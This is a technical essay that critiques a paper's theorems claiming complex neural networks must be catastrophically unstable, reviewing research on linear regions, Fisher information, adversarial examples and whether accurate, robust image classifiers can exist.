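Yao also assumes that the number of linear regions is exponential in the number of neurons. That is a theoretical maximum, and it requires depth. For a network with n₀ inputs and one layer of n₁ ReLUs, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives the maximum as the sum of the binomial coefficients "n₁ choose i" for i from 0 to n₀. Yao's main example has 100 neurons and two inputs. In a single layer, these make at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 regions, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰.

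With carefully chosen weights, a deep network can compute a function whose number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the network's size. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes a network of 3n + 4 neurons that computes a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases removed most of the teeth.

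They then counted regions in ordinary networks trained to 95–98% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Before training, a line through the space of images crossed about as many regions as the network had neurons. The count dipped early in training and then recovered, staying within a small factor of its starting value. A network with three layers of 64 neurons would therefore have roughly 200 regions along a line, while the general upper limit is 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) likewise contrasts the exponential maximum with measured counts that grow linearly. In practice, a designer has to aim for exponentially many regions to get them, and *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) is about how to do this.

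Kinks do lie close to most inputs. Across 10,000 sample points, Hanin and Rolnick found that the average distance to the nearest kink was between 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of neurons, or between 0.002 and 0.008 for the network with 192 neurons. Larger networks have closer kinks, as Yao says. But a network is unlikely to give different labels to two inputs in the same linear region, so Hanin and Rolnick use this distance as a rough *lower* limit on how far away adversarial examples typically are, and the nearest one may be many kinks away.

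### Checking the formulas

Yao's Theorem 3.3 puts an upper limit on the share of inputs that are safe:

safe share ≤ K × exp(−αC/δᵈ)

Here C is the network's complexity, measured by its number of neurons or parameters, d is the number of inputs, and K and α are positive constants. As δ shrinks, 1/δᵈ grows without limit and the permitted share of safe inputs falls to zero, but for a continuous function the share of safe inputs must rise to one.

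The mistake seems to be in the last step of the sketch, where Yao considers the chance that a ball of radius δ misses every kink and attributes the term 1/δᵈ to the ball's volume. But that volume is proportional to δᵈ, and a smaller ball is more likely to miss. With δᵈ in the formula instead, the limit would allow practically every image to be safe in any network that anyone could build, because δᵈ is 10⁻⁶¹⁴⁴ for 3,072 pixel values and δ = 0.01.

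Theorem 5.1 is specific to ReLU networks. For N neurons and inputs within a distance R of the centre, it puts the unsafe share at no less than

1 − exp(−Σ (N choose k) × cₖ × (δ/R)^(d−k+1))

where the sum runs over k from 1 to d and the cₖ are geometric constants. Theorem 5.3 replaces this with 1 − exp(−αC/δ^(d−1)) for large networks. The two formulas move in opposite directions as δ shrinks.

| Formula in Yao's paper | How δ enters the exponent | Unsafe share as δ shrinks |
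|---|---|---|
| Theorem 3.3 | 1/δᵈ | At least a share that rises towards 1 |
| Theorem 5.1 | (δ/R)^(d−k+1) | Lower limit falls to 0 |
| Example 5.2, for d = 2 | δ/R and (δ/R)² | Lower limit falls to 0 |
| Theorem 5.3 | 1/δ^(d−1) | Lower limit rises to 1 |

Example 5.2 applies Theorem 5.1 to 100 neurons and two inputs, with δ = 0.01 and R = 1. Yao concludes that over 40% of the input space is "catastrophically unstable". The theorem pairs single kink lines with (δ/R)² and their crossings with δ/R, but the example swaps them. Yao gives no values for c₁ and c₂, and constants that yield the example's 43% could yield anything from 0.6% to nearly 100% with the theorem's exponents.

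The example's geometry is right, since a strip around a line has an area proportional to its width. Its answer is also plausible as a count of inputs near a kink. If 100 lines cross a disc of radius 1 at random angles and random distances from the centre, a point away from the rim has about a 63% chance of lying within 0.01 of at least one line. But the calculation doesn't measure how much the output changes at those lines, so it can't show that any of the points is unstable.

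From Theorem 5.3, Yao derives the largest complexity that a safe network can have. For two inputs, δ = 0.001 and an unsafe share of at most 1%, this limit is 0.000028. No network has that few neurons, so the formula rules out every network, including one that always returns 7, for which no input is catastrophic. A very large network is also a counterexample if all the weights in its last layer are zero, because its output is then constant.

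Yao then applies a rounded limit of 10⁻⁵ parameters to two real systems. OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which Yao takes to have about 10¹² parameters, exceeds it by a factor of 10¹⁷. ResNet-152, an image classifier to which Yao assigns 10⁸ parameters, exceeds it by a factor of 10¹³. But the limit depends on the number of inputs, d, and Yao calculated it for d = 2. ResNet-152 usually takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so its d is 150,528. Yao's formula sets α to ln 2 divided by d factorial, and for this d the factorial is so large that the limit is about 10²⁶²⁰⁰⁰ parameters, which means the paper should have classed ResNet-152 as safe.

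Theorem 5.7, on "depth amplification", also does not show that depth increases the unsafe share. Yao writes the unsafe share of an L-layer network as the one-layer share raised to the power L, plus unspecified "interaction terms". A share below one shrinks when raised to a power. With 0.43 per layer, ten layers give 0.0002, so any amplification would have to come from the unspecified terms.

Yao asks why networks work at all if nearly every input is unsafe. Part of Yao's answer is that real data occupy a much lower-dimensional part of the input space, where random inputs are unlikely to trigger a catastrophe. Such a part can have zero volume, in which case a theorem about nearly all of the input space by volume would not show that any photograph is unsafe.

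### The "Impossibility Sandwich"

Yao compares the safe limit on complexity, C₀, with the minimum complexity a network needs to be useful, C_min, and argues that C_min is always far larger. Any useful network would then be too complex to be safe. But C₀ is smaller than the complexity of a single neuron, so useless networks exceed the limit too.

The argument for C_min has a separate problem. Yao bases it on the mutual information between inputs and outputs, which measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output, and says this is large for any non-trivial task. But mutual information can't exceed the information in the output, which is one bit for telling pandas from wombats, about 10 bits for 1,000 equally common categories, and at most 17 bits for a choice among 100,000 words.

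Mutual information also doesn't measure how much a network has to store. Parity on 11 bits and a random labelling of the same inputs both have about one bit of mutual information, but only the random labelling needs a long description. Description length would be a better basis for C_min, and for some tasks, such as naming thousands of species, it would give a large minimum. But a large minimum implies impossibility only if something also limits the size of a safe network.

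Rigorous theorems relate instability to network size, but they don't establish such a limit. On the purpose-built tasks of Bastounis and colleagues, a restriction on size prevents stability, and lifting it makes stability possible. Yao's argument requires size itself to prevent stability.

### Fisher information

In Theorem 3.5, Yao tries to show that real tasks make networks unstable. The evidence comes from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. Each eigenvalue measures the strength of the response to one combination of weight changes. Yao states that in all high-performing networks the largest eigenvalue is typically 10⁶ to 10⁸ times the smallest, that the complexity of real tasks forces this pattern, and that the pattern guarantees "catastrophic behavioral instabilities".

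But the matrix concerns changes to the weights, whereas an adversarial example changes the input while the weights stay fixed. Consider a model that predicts a number as wx + 1000v, with weights w and v. Suppose its errors have a variance of 1, and its inputs x have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The Fisher matrix then has eigenvalues of 1 and 1,000,000, and their ratio is in Yao's range. Yet if w is 0.001, the output barely responds to the input. Replacing 1000v with a single weight u also reduces the ratio to 1 without changing which functions the model can represent.

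Sensitivity to weights and to inputs do have a real connection through the first layer, which multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W. The chain rule gives

slope in x ≤ (size of W) × (slope in W) / (length of x)

so a network that responds weakly to changes in its first-layer weights can't respond very strongly to changes in its input, unless those weights are large or the input is short. Yao needs the converse, that a strong response to weights implies a strong response to inputs, and the inequality doesn't provide it. The paper also appeals to the natural gradient, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix and can become enormous when some eigenvalues are tiny. That quantity is a step that some training methods take. It has no role once the weights are fixed.

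The claim about causes has even less support. Yao's source for the pattern of eigenvalues is a 2019 study by Karakida, Akaho and Amari, who derived the pattern mathematically for wide networks with random weights. If the pattern exists before a network has seen any data, the complexity of real tasks can't be its cause.

Many researchers read the near-zero eigenvalues as a sign of simplicity. In a model that computes (w₁ + w₂)x, raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount doesn't change the output, so one eigenvalue is zero. The model has two weights but behaves as if it had one. Physicists call models "sloppy" when their output depends strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on the rest. A sloppy model also takes fewer bits to describe, because the description can leave out combinations of weights that make no difference to the output.

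Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models with this kind of redundancy, builds on the same observation. In *Embryology of AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet of the research group Timaeus describe singularities as places where a model can change internally without outward effect. These singularities are in the space of weights, whereas Yao looks for catastrophes in the space of inputs. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, presents this degeneracy as the reason networks work on new data. Yao, by contrast, suggests that training methods that avoid the singularities of the Fisher matrix might make models more stable.

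Researchers disagree about how well the theory describes real networks. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that the theory's approximations may be very inaccurate for large networks with finite data, and that its exact results require perfect rather than approximate redundancies. These limitations are a reason to be cautious about equating near-zero eigenvalues with simplicity, but they don't support interpreting those eigenvalues as instability.

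## Whether adversarial examples show that the task is unstable

The claim that real tasks are unstable has to rest on adversarial examples, because singularity theory and the Fisher matrix provide no information about real tasks such as recognizing pandas. Yao calls the universal existence of adversarial examples "empirical proof" of the claim. The argument's premises are that successful models have adversarial examples and that a successful model computes the function its task requires. If both are true, that function must be unstable.

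A model computes the target function only where it is right, and at an adversarial example it is wrong by definition. When added noise makes a network label a panda "gibbon", the picture still shows a panda. If the correct label had also changed to "gibbon", the network would have been right, and the picture would not be an adversarial example. If anything, each adversarial example is evidence that the target function is stable there. High accuracy on test photographs doesn't change this, because practically none of them contain such noise.

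Yao could drop the assumption that the correct label stays the same when an image is altered. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) admits that this is an assumption. An altered photograph no longer records a real scene, so what stood in front of the camera doesn't settle its label. Perhaps the speckled panda counts as a gibbon by some standard, but then the network answered correctly and the example doesn't show a failure. Yao needs the network's answer to be both correct, to be evidence about the task, and wrong, to be evidence of a danger.

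Yao also notes that adversarial examples appear across architectures, training procedures and kinds of problem, and takes this as a sign that nobody can correct them. A property shared by all tasks would explain why they are so widespread, but so would a property shared by the training methods. A task whose target function is known exactly can help to distinguish between these explanations.

### Two spheres

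Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built such a task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first titled *Adversarial Spheres*. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions, written as a list of 500 numbers. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. The target function adds up the squares of the 500 numbers and compares the total with a threshold. It is also smooth, since the score "distance from the centre minus 1.15" has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The score's absolute value is 0.15 at every data point, so moving a point by less than 0.15 cannot flip its label.

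The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLUs on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors by moving each point along its sphere. This keeps the point's distance from the centre the same, so its correct label can't change. On the inner sphere, the errors they found were on average only 0.18 from the random starting points. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

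A simpler network shows how this can happen. In suitably rotated coordinates, it computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "outer" if the sum is above 1. It is right about every point if all 500 weights lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, yet most of its weights were outside this range. (The paper's text says 325 of them, and a figure caption says 394.)

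The network can classify points correctly even when every weight is wrong. Suppose, for example, that 250 weights are 1.2 and the other 250 are 0.4. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group, so the sum is about 0.8 and the network correctly answers "inner". On the outer sphere the sum is 1.69 times as large, about 1.35, which also gives the correct answer. The network misclassifies an inner point only if at least three-quarters of the point's squared length falls in the first group. That happens to fewer than one random point in 10¹⁶, but an adversary can make it happen by moving a typical point a distance of 0.26.

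Gilmer and colleagues prove that high dimensions bring errors close to almost everything. On a globe, a region covering 1% of the surface fits above 78 degrees north, far from most places. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever way the poles point, and a polar cap with 1% of the surface starts only about 0.1 above the equator. A cap is also the shape that keeps errors furthest from the average point. For any classifier, however it works, this gives a limit of roughly

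average distance to an error ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% puts the limit at about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million raises it only to about 0.23.

The limit applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and this task can be done without any. When the researchers gave the simpler network fresh points throughout training instead of reusing a million, all 500 weights ended up in the correct range and no adversarial examples remained. So a stable solution existed, and the same network could learn it. The version trained on a million points was successful by any ordinary test but still had adversarial examples, so Yao's conclusion doesn't follow. Among the 60 networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained for comparison, those with lower error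 rates had errors that were further away, which is the opposite of Yao's claim that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable.

The theorem is about spheres and may explain less about images. For MNIST's handwritten digits, the researchers constructed a set that contains 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so geometry doesn't force errors on digits to be that close.

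### Fragile features that predict the label

A better argument for Yao's conclusion starts from the data instead of the target function. Photographs may contain fragile features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can remove or reverse. The most accurate classifier would use every pattern that helps, including these. It would then be unstable even though the correct labels are stable, and making it stable would reduce its accuracy.

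Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that such patterns exist in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is clearly above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an adversary picks the worst permitted perturbation of each input. Fragile features are useful but not robustly useful.

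To test whether real photographs contain them, the researchers trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and then altered the training pictures. For each picture they chose a class at random, such as "ship" for a picture of a dog. They changed the picture slightly until the network answered "ship", and stored it with that label. A person looking through the new collection would see ordinary pictures with random labels. Yet a second network trained only on these pictures got 63.3% of unaltered test pictures right, where guessing would get 10%. When the experiment was repeated on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the second network got 87.9%. Networks trained on the original pictures scored 95.3% and 96.6%.

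In a harder version, all the images in a class got the same wrong label, so every dog was labelled "ship". A network that learned what dogs look like would then get dogs wrong on the normal test. The new network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet, so it must have learned patterns that people don't notice. In one of several published replies, Gabriel Goh found that some visible information does leak into the randomly labelled pictures, but that a network gains only a little accuracy from it.

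Preetum Nakkiran replied with adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Training on adversarial examples made in the usual way gave 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. Training on Nakkiran's kind gave 11.3% and 7.8%, which is no better than guessing. Crawford and colleagues call Nakkiran's kind bugs because they exploit a blind spot of one network.

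They also estimated how common bugs are. For each successful attack, they checked whether the altered picture changed the outputs of four more networks that differed from the first only in their random starting weights. When each pixel value could change by at most 1/255, about 64% of the successful examples left the other networks' outputs nearly the same. At 8/255 the figure was 0.2%. So many of the adversarial examples with the smallest changes, which look most alarming, are not evidence about the task, because other networks trained on the same data don't share the weakness.

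In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether the remaining features are useful in any deeper sense. They trained networks with labels and with three methods that need none, such as filling in hidden patches of a picture, and measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned. With CIFAR-10 pictures containing only robust features, the worst of the four methods kept 79% of the accuracy it reached with normal pictures. With only fragile features, the worst method kept 31%. They conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. That doesn't contradict the result of Ilyas and colleagues, because a pattern can predict labels even if some learners miss it.

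But a predictive pattern may not be necessary, because another pattern may carry the same information. Accuracy requires fragile features only if the robust ones are not enough. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple distribution with many perfectly accurate classifiers, one of which is also perfectly robust. Standard training produces a fragile classifier, while training against perturbations produces the robust one.

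Results on medical images suggest that avoiding fragile features does reduce accuracy. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five image collections and got accuracy well above chance on all five. When they instead trained networks to resist perturbations, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on tissue slides and from 82.9% to 72.6% on retinal scans. The training method may have caused some of this loss, so the loss does not directly measure what fragile features contribute.

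The ranking reversed when the researchers altered the images with noise, blur and contrast shifts. The ordinary network then scored 24.9% on the tissue slides and 27.7% on the retinal scans, while the robust one scored 45.8% and 60.9%. Chest X-rays were the only images on which the robust network did not score higher. Which classifier is most accurate therefore depends on where the images come from, and a hospital with a different scanner might find the robust network more useful.

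Fragile features can also mislead a network on unaltered pictures. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary and a robust network on 50,000 such pictures from ImageNet. On 4.3% of them, only the robust network was right. With the fine detail filtered out, the ordinary network got nearly a third of those right too. On 10% of all the pictures, though, only the ordinary network was right.

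### A distribution where accuracy does require them

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a case where robust features alone don't give the highest accuracy. Each input has one strong clue to its label and many weak ones. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the strong clue is a +1 or −1 that matches it 95% of the time. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label. One weak clue is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its mean of 0.03 or −0.03 is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

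An adversary who can shift every number by up to 0.06 can move the average of the weak clues from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on that average is then wrong more than 99% of the time. A shift of 0.06 can't turn the strong clue from 1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate with or without the adversary.

No classifier can have both advantages. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the strong clue is right with probability p, then

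robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × ordinary error rate

For p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19 times the ordinary error rate, so a classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% has at most 19%. This is because the weak clues of an altered +1 input have the same distribution as those of an unaltered −1 input. To be right about nearly all unaltered inputs, a classifier must follow the weak clues when the strong one disagrees, so it also follows them after the adversary has changed them.

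Very high accuracy on this distribution does require instability, which more data would not fix, but it doesn't require a complex function. The classifier averages the clues, and its score never changes by more than the largest change to any clue, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. It is fragile only because its margin is 0.03. So even where the repaired argument works, it doesn't support the claim that useful functions are "complex and catastrophe-ridden".

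It is also debatable whether the classifier makes a mistake on the altered input. For an unaltered input with the same clues, the odds would typically be about three million to one that the label was −1. The answer −1 is wrong only because the label was +1 before the adversary changed the input. With speckled pandas, the label has an independent check, since a person can look at the altered picture and still see a panda.

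Photographs resemble this distribution if their robust features leave real doubt about the label. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that they might, because networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) offers another explanation for the trade-off seen in practice. It gives distributions on which an accurate and robust classifier exists but every classifier from a simpler family is fragile. If this explanation is right, the data don't make the trade-off unavoidable, and researchers may be searching among networks that are too simple.

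### Signal, noise or artefact

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) accepts that many fragile features are not noise, since they predict labels on new pictures. But he argues that they could be artefacts rather than facts about pandas, meaning that they are useful for prediction but partly produced by the method of observation. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows where the light came from, but it is as much a product of the lens as of the scene.

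Buckner doesn't dismiss fragile features just because people can't see them. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and may see striking markings on plumage that looks drab to us. Buckner speculates that networks that predict how proteins fold may likewise rely on patterns spread across the whole molecule that no person could grasp. How a protein folds doesn't depend on human judgment, so a pattern that people find meaningless could belong to the target function. But people decide what counts as the correct label for an animal in a photograph, so a pattern that no person responds to can't change that label.

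One test Buckner proposes is whether a feature appears under many different learning methods. Three years later, Li and colleagues in effect ran this test by comparing four learning methods, and the fragile features from CIFAR-10 did badly. Another test Buckner proposes is to change the feature and see whether anything else in the world changes as predicted. For example, if chemists could produce a chosen fold by adjusting the pattern in a protein, the pattern would be unlikely to be an artefact.

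Buckner also draws on a distinction by Goh, who uses the term "containments" for fragile features that mix a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Petersen and Zech's score 0.01*a* + *b* has this form, because only *a* helps with classification and *b* just makes the score easy to flip. A classifier can replace a containment with the robust feature inside it and lose nothing. Ilyas and colleagues argue that their results must come from something else, since a network that learned only the useless part would do no better than chance on normal pictures.

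### How stable human judgement is

If people decide what a photograph shows, the target function is only as stable as their judgement. Elsayed and colleagues tested the stability of that judgement in 38 people. They added a first layer to each of ten networks to imitate the blur of the human eye, then perturbed pictures to fool all ten at once. The changes were visible, as large as 32/255 of the pixel range. Participants saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

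In the cat-and-dog sessions, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on the perturbed pictures than on clean ones. To check that the pictures had not simply become harder to see, the researchers also showed them with the same perturbation turned upside down, and 22 of the 35 did worse when it was the right way up. Participants also saw pictures for which neither answer was right, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", and they picked the intended animal more often than chance. With unlimited time, however, the perturbations generally didn't change people's answers, so the correct label stayed the same if it is defined as the one people give after a proper look.

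Later studies disagree. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report the effect named in their title, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), 87% of participants did better than chance at identifying the label a machine had given to an altered picture, but they were guessing the machine's mistake, not making it themselves. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that even this agreement between people and machines fell to near chance after controlling for which images and answer options the participants saw.

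The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo tested adversarial perturbations on people. They made the perturbations with networks trained to be robust, and showed people the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. Perturbations with a Euclidean size of up to 30 changed what people saw, while random ones of size 30 had no effect. Two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart, so some photographs of one animal are surprisingly close to pictures that people take for another.

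This is evidence that correct labels can change over a fairly short distance, if people still give the new answer after a longer look. The distance is not tiny, though. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of Euclidean size 30 typically shifts each colour value by about 20/255. By comparison, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Crawford and colleagues attacked fell to 0.7% accuracy when no value could change by more than 5/255.

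## Whether an accurate and smooth classifier exists

If a photograph's correct label changes only when the photograph changes visibly, some classifier may be both accurate and stable on every photograph in a collection. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves that such a classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart, and reports the measured distances between classes in four image collections.

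### A classifier built from distances

Yang and colleagues call data *r*-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2*r* apart. For each class *i*, they define a score

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

and the classifier picks the class with the lowest score.

A photograph of a panda in the data has a panda score of 0, because it belongs to that class. Its other scores are at least 2, because every member of another class is at least 2*r* away. If the photograph is changed by less than *r*, the triangle inequality implies that each distance also changes by less than *r*, so each score changes by less than 1. The panda score stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the label is still "panda". The classifier therefore labels every input in the data correctly, and the label stays correct under any change smaller than half the separation.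 Its scores are smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of 1/*r*.

The proof doesn't use the classes' shape or description length, so it guarantees a stable solution but not a simple one. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) shows the difference using parity. With bits written as −1 and +1, any two different inputs differ by 2 in at least one coordinate. Parity is therefore well separated when distance means the largest change to a coordinate, but the stability guarantee doesn't cover flipping a whole bit. A decision tree, which tests one feature at a time, still needs at least γ2ᵈ nodes to beat guessing by γ on *d* bits. For 60% accuracy on 30 bits, that is more than 100 million nodes.

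### Measured separations

For every training and test image, Yang and colleagues found the nearest training image with a different label. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value. They did this for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some of ImageNet's categories grouped into nine classes).

| Collection | Smallest separation in the training set | Half of it | Usual perturbation | Half the separation ÷ perturbation |
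|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 18 |

For CIFAR-10, half of 0.212 is 0.106, or about 27/255, so the distance classifier would keep the right label for every training picture under changes 3.4 times as large as those researchers usually test. The margin for MNIST is narrower than a comparison with perturbations of 0.1 suggests, because many experiments use 0.3.

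The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training examples. Two were copies of the same picture, one labelled "1" and the other "5", and the third was clearly mislabelled. Restricted ImageNet had three duplicated pictures, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy images. No classifier can match both labels of a duplicate, but these conflicts come from mistakes in the datasets, not from abrupt changes in what pictures show.

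Later measurements give a smaller margin for finer categories. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, found a smallest separation of 0.067 between classes in CIFAR-100. Half of that is 0.034, barely above the usual perturbation size of 0.031. STL10, a collection of larger photographs in ten classes, had a separation of 0.369.

### What the measurements leave open

Classes in a sample can be separated simply because the sample is sparse. When Yang and colleagues repeated their measurements with random labels, the smallest separation in CIFAR-10 fell only from 0.212 to 0.125. Much of the separation in CIFAR-10 must therefore come from how far apart any two of its photographs are, regardless of what they show. This is also why Béthune and colleagues' smooth network could fit random labels. The labels matter more in MNIST, where randomizing them cut the smallest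 separation from 0.737 to 0.231.

Adding more pictures can reduce the smallest separation between classes but never increase it. If we count every possible image, the classes must touch, since a photograph of a panda can fade gradually into one of a wombat. Yang and colleagues reply that such images are rare enough not to appear in the test sets, where the closest CIFAR-10 picture was 0.220 from a training picture of another class. They also cite two studies which found that the minimum error rate every classifier must have under typical perturbations of standard datasets is zero. These results support the existence of a stable classifier for photographs like those in the benchmarks, but they are weaker evidence for uncurated photographs.

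The construction also requires knowing every input that belongs to each class. With only a sample, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image. Park and colleagues tested this with the same pixel distance and got error rates of 21% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 95% on CIFAR-100. (These figures appear under the heading "accuracy", but are error rates according to the text.) Random guessing on CIFAR-10 has an error rate of 90%. Even well-separated classes can be so spread out that a new picture of a dog is closer to a training picture of a ship than to any training picture of a dog.

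Park and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is intrinsic to the pixel space. But their result covers only nearest neighbours, one way of learning from a sample, so it doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about whether a suitable function exists. Ordinary networks trained on the same data get about 94% of CIFAR-10 test pictures right, so the failure of nearest neighbours doesn't limit other methods.

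Neural networks can represent the stable function. Yang and colleagues trained standard networks with access to the test pictures. Under attack, the networks classified 99.98% of the pictures correctly on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gives a recipe for networks whose units compute distances. Each hidden unit stores one training example, which makes the network perfectly robust on a separated training set. Both results amount to memorizing the answers, so neither shows how to classify new pictures correctly.

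### Records whose classes overlap

Data other than photographs can be much less separated. Moshkovitz and colleagues measured 13 tables of records, with every feature scaled to between 0 and 1. In eight of them, no two nearly identical records had different labels. To make that true of compasbin, which describes criminal defendants by 12 yes-or-no features, they had to remove 32% of the records. For ficobin, a table of credit applicants, they had to remove 21%. People with the same recorded features had different outcomes, so no classifier that sees only those features can be fully accurate.

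That kind of overlap limits accuracy without causing instability. Two different yes-or-no records are a distance of 1 apart, and a decision tree that splits each feature at one half gives the same label after any change smaller than 0.5. On compasbin, such a tree was right 67% of the time, and the nearest point with a different label was 0.5 away.

The spambase table, which describes emails by 57 numbers, has the opposite problem. Its classes don't overlap, but the closest two emails from different classes are only 0.000063 apart, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. An ordinary decision tree got 92% of the emails right, but the average distance needed to change its label rounds to 0.00. A tree trained for robustness raised that distance to 0.04 with 87% accuracy, and a third method reached 0.05 with 79%. These results fit the conflict between usefulness and stability that Yao describes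 but don't establish it, because one close pair doesn't mean that most emails lie near another class, and the comparison covers only a few simple kinds of model.

### Why adversarial examples can be unavoidable

Some theorems support the opposite conclusion to that of Yang and colleagues. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* proves that every classifier has adversarial examples if the data are spread out enough. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which generalizes the fact that a sphere has the smallest surface area of any shape with the same volume.

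1. A classifier divides the space of all possible pictures into regions, one for each label. At most one region can fill more than half of the space. Choose a label, say "panda", whose region fills half or less, so that the other labels together fill at least half.
2. Mark every picture within a distance ε of those other labels. An adversary can take any marked picture out of the panda region, unless it's outside already.
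3. The isoperimetric inequality gives the smallest volume that the marked pictures can have, whatever the shape of the boundary. In high dimensions, even this smallest volume is nearly the whole space.
4. The unmarked pictures are the only ones with a secure "panda" label, and they fill almost no volume. If real pandas are spread thinly over the space, few of them can be in there.

For pictures whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, with Euclidean distance, the result is

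share of pandas misclassified or within ε of another label ≥ 1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density of the panda class, relative to an even spread over all possible pictures. (The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a slip that later researchers corrected from its proof.) With an even spread, U is 1, and at least 99.3% of pandas are within a distance of 1 of another label. In a picture with 3,072 values, a distance of 1 means changing each value by about 0.018, or less than 5/255.

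A classifier that checks only whether the first pixel value exceeds one half shows why this happens. Changing that value by 0.5 can flip any picture's label, although the space of pictures is 55 across. Other classifiers can use many pixels, but the theorem shows that none can be much more stable.

The result is much weaker when distance means the largest change to any pixel value. At 8/255, the formula gives a share of at least −4, which is uninformative even for evenly spread data because a share can't be negative. The one-pixel classifier also shows why the result is weak here, because a change of 8/255 can flip its label on only about 6% of evenly spread pictures.

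### Whether photographs are spread out enough

Pictures spread evenly over the space of all possible pictures are random static, unlike photographs. If all photographs of pandas lie within a volume *v*, then U is at least 1/*v*. For the theorem to imply anything at a distance of 1, photographs of pandas would have to fill at least 0.7% of the space.

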